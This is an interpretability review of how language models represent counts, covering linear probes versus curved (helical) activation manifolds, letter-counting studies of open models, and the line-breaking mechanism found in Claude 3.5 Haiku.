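Suppose strings contain between 0 and 6 "c"s, and a network places these counts at equal steps along half a circle. Ordinary linear regression then predicts the count as 3 − 2.62x, where x is the first coordinate of the activation.

| Number of "c"s | Activation | Predicted number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0.4 |
| 1 | (0.87, 0.5) | 0.7 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 1.7 |
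| 3 | (0, 1) | 3 |
| 4 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 4.3 |
| 5 | (−0.87, 0.5) | 5.3 |
| 6 | (−1, 0) | 5.6 |

The predictions explain 98% of the variance in the count (R² = 0.98), but this does not mean that the network has a single direction for "one more c". Going from a count of 0 to 1 moves the activation by (−0.13, 0.5), while going from 3 to 4 moves it by (−0.5, −0.13), which is perpendicular to the first step.

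Regression would also succeed if each count had its own axis, because it could weight each axis by its count, from 0 to 6. The three arrangements differ in which sets of counts a hyperplane can separate from the rest.

| Arrangement | R² | "More than three" | "Exactly three" | "An odd number" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | separable | not separable | not separable |
| Half circle | 0.98 | separable | separable | not separable |
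| One axis per count | 1 | separable | separable | separable |

A straight line crosses a circle at most twice, so on the half circle it can separate any run of neighbouring counts from the rest, including a single count, but it can't separate odd counts from even ones. If the counts instead lie on a straight line, neither exact counts nor parity are linearly separable, and the same is true of letter shares under averaging attention.

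A classifier that chooses among several counts can't distinguish the arrangements either. If the activation is the count x, the classifier can score each candidate count c by c·x − c²/2 and choose the candidate with the highest score. For x = 2, the candidates 0, 1, 2 and 3 score 0, 1.5, 2 and 1.5, so it picks 2 even though no single threshold separates "exactly two" from the rest. Researchers have to look at the average activation for each count to distinguish the arrangements.

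### Letter counts the models get wrong

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy et al., 2026) tested 12 open models on prompts like "The number of p's in apple is". The models were base and instruction-tuned versions of six Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and LLaMA 3 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The correct answers to the 10,000 prompts were evenly divided among 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would be right 33% of the time.

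The base models did little better than that. Qwen and Gemma answered "1" to almost everything, while LLaMA spread its answers nearly evenly, whatever the word. Most of the instruction-tuned models alternated between "1" and "2", and accuracy was still only around 40%.

These models are fairly small and had to answer in one step. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) notes that by November 2025 the most advanced models could correctly count the "r"s in "strawberry" when asked directly, but slight variations could still mislead them.

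Datta and colleagues then trained linear probes for each letter and layer. Each probe had one weight vector per possible count and predicted the count with the highest score. The data contained 1,000 words for each count that had enough words, plus 1,000 words without the letter. No word appeared in both the training and test sets.

The probes at the last token of the word were more than 80% accurate in most layers of all the models. For Qwen2.5-3B, Datta and colleagues also found that probes for the count within a single token reached over 90% accuracy in the early layers, while probes at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, stayed below 80%. Probes could decode the correct count even for prompts that the model answered wrongly.

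Keeping the test words separate rules out memorisation, but some shortcuts remain. Words with three "e"s tend to be long, so a probe could use information about length. Related words such as "apple" and "apples" could also be split between the training and test sets. Few words contain more than one of a rare letter like "q", so the probe may only have to detect whether the letter is present, which is already possible from the embeddings. An average over all letters could therefore overstate how well the activations encode counts above one.

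### Whether late layers suppress the answer

To find where the models go wrong, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies a model's final readout to activations from earlier layers. At each point, they measured the gap

P(the answer the model eventually gives) − P(the correct answer).

They averaged this over about 100 prompts that the model answered wrongly. The gap grew mainly in the last two layers.

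| Component | Growth of the gap in Qwen2.5-3B | Growth of the gap in LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward part of the second-to-last layer | 4 points | negligible |
| Attention heads of the last layer | 9 points | 0.2 points |
| Feedforward part of the last layer | 8 points | 7.5 points |

Datta and colleagues call these components negative circuits and argue that they suppress a correct answer the model has already computed. The evidence for suppression is weaker than the evidence that the count is decodable. The analysis includes only wrong answers, and a wrong answer must finish ahead of the correct one, so if the gap between them starts near zero, it has to grow somewhere in the model. The gap can also grow without the correct answer losing any probability, if the wrong answer gains more. In Qwen, the last layer reportedly raises the probability of the favoured answer by about 30%,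 which is more than the gap grows there. If both figures are percentage points for the same prompts, the correct answer became more likely too.

Datta and colleagues' second method was activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt such as "The number of a's in ada is", replaced one of its activations with the matching one from a prompt about "apple", and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the correct answer for "apple". They found no attention head that specialised in carrying letter counts to the end of the prompt. Effects of less than 5% appeared across many layers, while patching one late head in Qwen2.5-3B moved the preference 10–15% the wrong way. They report no results from a more direct test, which would be to remove the suspected components and check whether the model then counts correctly.

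Larger models may also be better at carrying letter information to the answer. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a store of letter information at the word, which doesn't depend on the question, from a signal that appears in late layers in response to the question. The late signal grows with model size, and in large models a linear probe could extract more from it than from the store. Late layers might add information, or they might only make existing information easier for a linear probe to extract. The paper doesn't include nonlinear probes at the word, which could have distinguished these explanations, or edits to activations to test whether the models use the signal.

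### Letter counts in random strings

*SUBTOKENTEST* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026), which presents a benchmark of practical tasks that depend on individual characters, addressed some of the shortcuts by probing strings that aren't words. It used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and four kinds of text: 39,831 English words, the same words with most letters replaced by look-alike characters, and random strings of lowercase letters and of symbols, both with the same lengths as the words.

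For each layer, from the embeddings (layer 0) to layer 28, Hou and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the count of every character in the alphabet from the activation of the string's last token. They used 90% of the strings for training and the rest for testing. Because most letters are missing from most words, they measured macro F1, which gives every count equal weight, instead of accuracy.

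Probes trained on mismatched activations and labels had an F1 of about 0.16 for all four kinds of text. Probes trained on matched activations and labels scored much higher, but Hou and colleagues show those scores only as curves.

| Layers | What happened to the score |
|---|---|
| 0 | low, because the last token's embedding contains nothing about earlier tokens |
| 1 to about 3 | rose sharply |
| About 3 to 20 | stayed level or fell slightly |
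| About 20 to 28 | stable for words, but rose again for the other three kinds of text |

We would expect this early rise if attention gathers letter information from a string's tokens. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) describes a much smaller network that reads one symbol at a time. Linear probes applied after its first block recovered counts of individual symbols with at least 99% accuracy when rounded.

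Scores were highest for ordinary words and symbols, lower for words with look-alike characters and lowest for random letters. Random letters are the most informative case, because a probe can't use grammar or familiar endings to predict which letters they contain. A probe could still use length as a shortcut, since longer strings contain more of most letters.

As in the previous study, decodable information didn't guarantee correct answers. The model was right only 2% of the time when Hou and colleagues asked it to show a word growing letter by letter as someone types it. GPT-5, a much more capable model that reasons before answering, was right 99% of the time.

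### How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line

Language models get more training in counting the characters in a line. Many documents in their training data have lines of limited width, so predicting the next token requires a count of the characters already in the current line. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They removed the line breaks from prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually predicted the breaks correctly.

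In one of their examples, lines can have up to 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop. Only eight are left, so the model should start a new line. Gurnee and colleagues found that it reaches this decision in several steps:

1. Each token's embedding contains information about the token's length.
2. Attention heads in the first layer estimate the number of characters since the last line break. For the first few tokens of a line, a head attends to the break. After that, it spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output corresponds roughly to the number of tokens since the break times the average token length, with a correction for long or short tokens. Heads in the next layer refine the estimate.
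3. At each line break, other heads use a similar method to calculate the width of the line that has just ended.
4. Later heads, called boundary heads, compare the current count with the line width and estimate how many characters are left.
5. Near the end of the network, the model combines this estimate with the length of the next word.

A linear regression on activations after the second step predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. However, when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, similar to a helix, rather than a straight line. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between these averages. A method similar to a sparse autoencoder also found ten features that each respond to a limited range of counts, such as 35 to 55, with wider ranges for larger counts.

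One reason for the curve is that it can leave more space between neighbouring counts while keeping their vectors at similar lengths. On a straight line, the vector for 150 characters would have to be much longer than the vector for one character, or neighbouring counts would be too close together to distinguish. Transformers also rescale their activations, which removes much of the difference in length.

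The other reason is that a curve makes comparison easier. An attention head compares two vectors with a dot product. If the count i and the width k were single numbers, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing with i instead of peaking near the end of the line. In a simplified two-dimensional version, the count is a point on a circle at angle αi and the width is a point at angle αk. A head that rotates one of them by αε gets the dot product

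cos(α(k − i − ε)),

which is highest when exactly ε characters are left. With ε = 8, the peak is at 42 characters for a width of 50 and at 72 for a width of 80, so the same head works for many widths.

A single boundary head can't distinguish every distance. For example, one produced similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left. The model therefore uses several heads with different values of ε, and their combined output follows a two-dimensional curve.

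In the last step, the model represents the number of characters left, r, and the length of the next word, l, in nearly perpendicular directions. The word fits if r − l ≥ 0, so a hyperplane can separate the cases where the model should break the line from those where it shouldn't. On real text, such a hyperplane had an AUC of 0.91. The errors came partly from the simple classifier and partly from the model's wrong guesses about the next word. The final decision is therefore close to linearly separable, although the representations of the earlier counts are curved.

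### Edits along the curve

Gurnee and colleagues also edited the count, using a version of the difference of means. They subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count c:

h′ = h − μ(true count) + μ(c).

Changing only the six-dimensional part of the activation that holds the count changed where the model broke the line. Removing this part made predictions much worse mainly where the next token was a line break. The model therefore uses the curve, and adding the difference between the mean activations for two counts can move an activation along it. But each pair of counts has its own difference, so no single vector adds ten characters at every point on the curve.

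The researchers also used their understanding of the heads to mislead the model. In listings of code changes, "@@" marks the start of a section. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the line's length, heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to "@@", and the model became less likely to break the line correctly. Most of the other 180 two-character sequences they tested had only moderate effects.

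These results were hard to find with probes alone. Gurnee and colleagues started with one-dimensional regression probes but made little progress because they didn't yet know which quantities the model stored or where. For example, they hadn't expected the model to represent the line width only at line breaks.

### The same count in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the curve in seven open models. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and trained a linear regression probe in each layer. They then averaged the activations for each count and measured how much of the variation between these averages lay in three dimensions.

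| Model | Best R² | Best layer | Variation in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.868 | 11 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.852 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.791 | 5 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.744 | 3 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.724 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.491 | 18 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 0.363 | 6 | 78.8% |

In the models with a clear signal, the averages formed a smooth curve, often a helix. Sparse autoencoder features again responded to limited ranges of counts; one in Llama3.1-8B was most active at about 62 characters. The probes were less accurate than those on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the best layer was never one of the first two.

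R² was a poor indicator of how well a model predicts line breaks. Pythia-160m had a slightly higher R² than Pythia-410m but predicted only 36.1% of line breaks correctly, compared with 63.8% for Pythia-410m. The Gemma-3 models predicted 64–75% correctly, even though the one that Sinii and Balagansky probed had an R² of only 0.491, so a count can be useful to a model even if linear regression predicts it poorly.

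These R² values don't show that the models count characters rather than tokens. Tokens average about 4.5 characters. If their lengths have a standard deviation of about 2.5 characters, the number of tokens since the last line break would predict the character count with an R² of about 0.94, higher than any value in the table. The better models' accuracy at breaking lines is stronger evidence that they count characters, because an estimate from the number of tokens would typically be off by about 14 characters after a full line of 150.

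Using a single line width also makes it hard to tell whether the probes found the number of characters already used or the number left. If every line can have 150 characters, the two always add up to 150, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. Sinii and Balagansky didn't edit activations or study boundary heads, so their results support the curved representation in other models, but not the full mechanism.

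A perfect helix may also be too simple a description. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted one to the activations of a base model and two fine-tuned versions. For counts from 20 to 300, the helix explained only 18–34% of the variance, much less than it did over a shorter range.

### Why the length of a token can look like a direction

Linear regression can also recover a token's length very accurately from a language model's token embeddings, once oddities such as a token of 512 spaces are removed. But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's embeddings for each token length from 1 to 14 characters, the averages followed a roughly circular pattern. This conflicts with what the regression result suggests, which is that one direction represents length and that adding it turns the representation of a three-character token into that of a four-character one.

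The two findings are compatible, partly because they come from different models but mainly because regression can predict counts well even when the activations lie on a curve. On the half circle above, it reached an R² of 0.98 although the steps between neighbouring counts pointed in different directions. As with other probes, the direction that measures length may not be the right one to add to the activations to change it. To test whether the counts lie on a straight line, researchers could compare the average step from three to four characters with the average step from ten to eleven.

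Token lengths also cover a much smaller range than character counts along a line, so their representation needs less curvature to keep neighbouring values apart. Similarly, the representation of the number of characters left on a line is only moderately curved in Haiku's late layers, where the relevant values run from about 1 to 15.

Editing the length direction has given mixed results. In an informal test on Pythia-70M, removing it from the embeddings barely affected where the model broke lines, but changing it in another model had a large effect. One possible explanation is that when counts lie on a curve, removing one direction leaves information about the count in others. For example, removing the first coordinate of the half circle leaves the second, which still distinguishes a count of 0 from a count of 3 but not from a count of 6.

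### Thresholds such as "more than 40 characters"

A pattern like "more than 40 characters since the last line break" can be linearly separable even if the count lies on a curve. There only needs to be a hyperplane with the part of the curve above 40 on one side and the rest on the other. Such a hyperplane exists for every threshold on the half circle, because the first coordinate falls steadily as the count rises. It also exists for a helix if position along the axis increases with the count. Separation fails if the curve returns to the same points, as on a clock face, where 1 and 13 are in the same place.

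For Haiku, the regression direction should work well. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, an R² of 0.985 would mean a typical error of about five characters. If the errors were also normally distributed and equally large at every count, using the predicted count to decide whether the true count exceeds 40 would be wrong for only about 3% of tokens, nearly all of them close to the threshold. This is an estimate, since Gurnee and colleagues didn't report a probe for thresholds, and it implies that the direction would classify tokens well but not separate them perfectly.

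Exact counts are harder to separate because individual activations vary around the average for each count. If these averages lie on a curve, the average for 40 characters may be separable from all the others. But Gurnee and colleagues' classifier for exact counts had a typical error of about five characters, so individual activations for 40 and 41 must overlap considerably.

The difference of means is also more reliable for thresholds than for exact counts. On the half circle, with all counts equally common, the difference for "more than three" is (−1.38, −0.14), which separates the two groups perfectly with a cutoff halfway between their means. For "exactly one", the difference is (1.01, −0.04), which gives a count of 0 a higher score than a count of 1. A trained probe could separate "exactly one" using the direction (0.87, 0.5).
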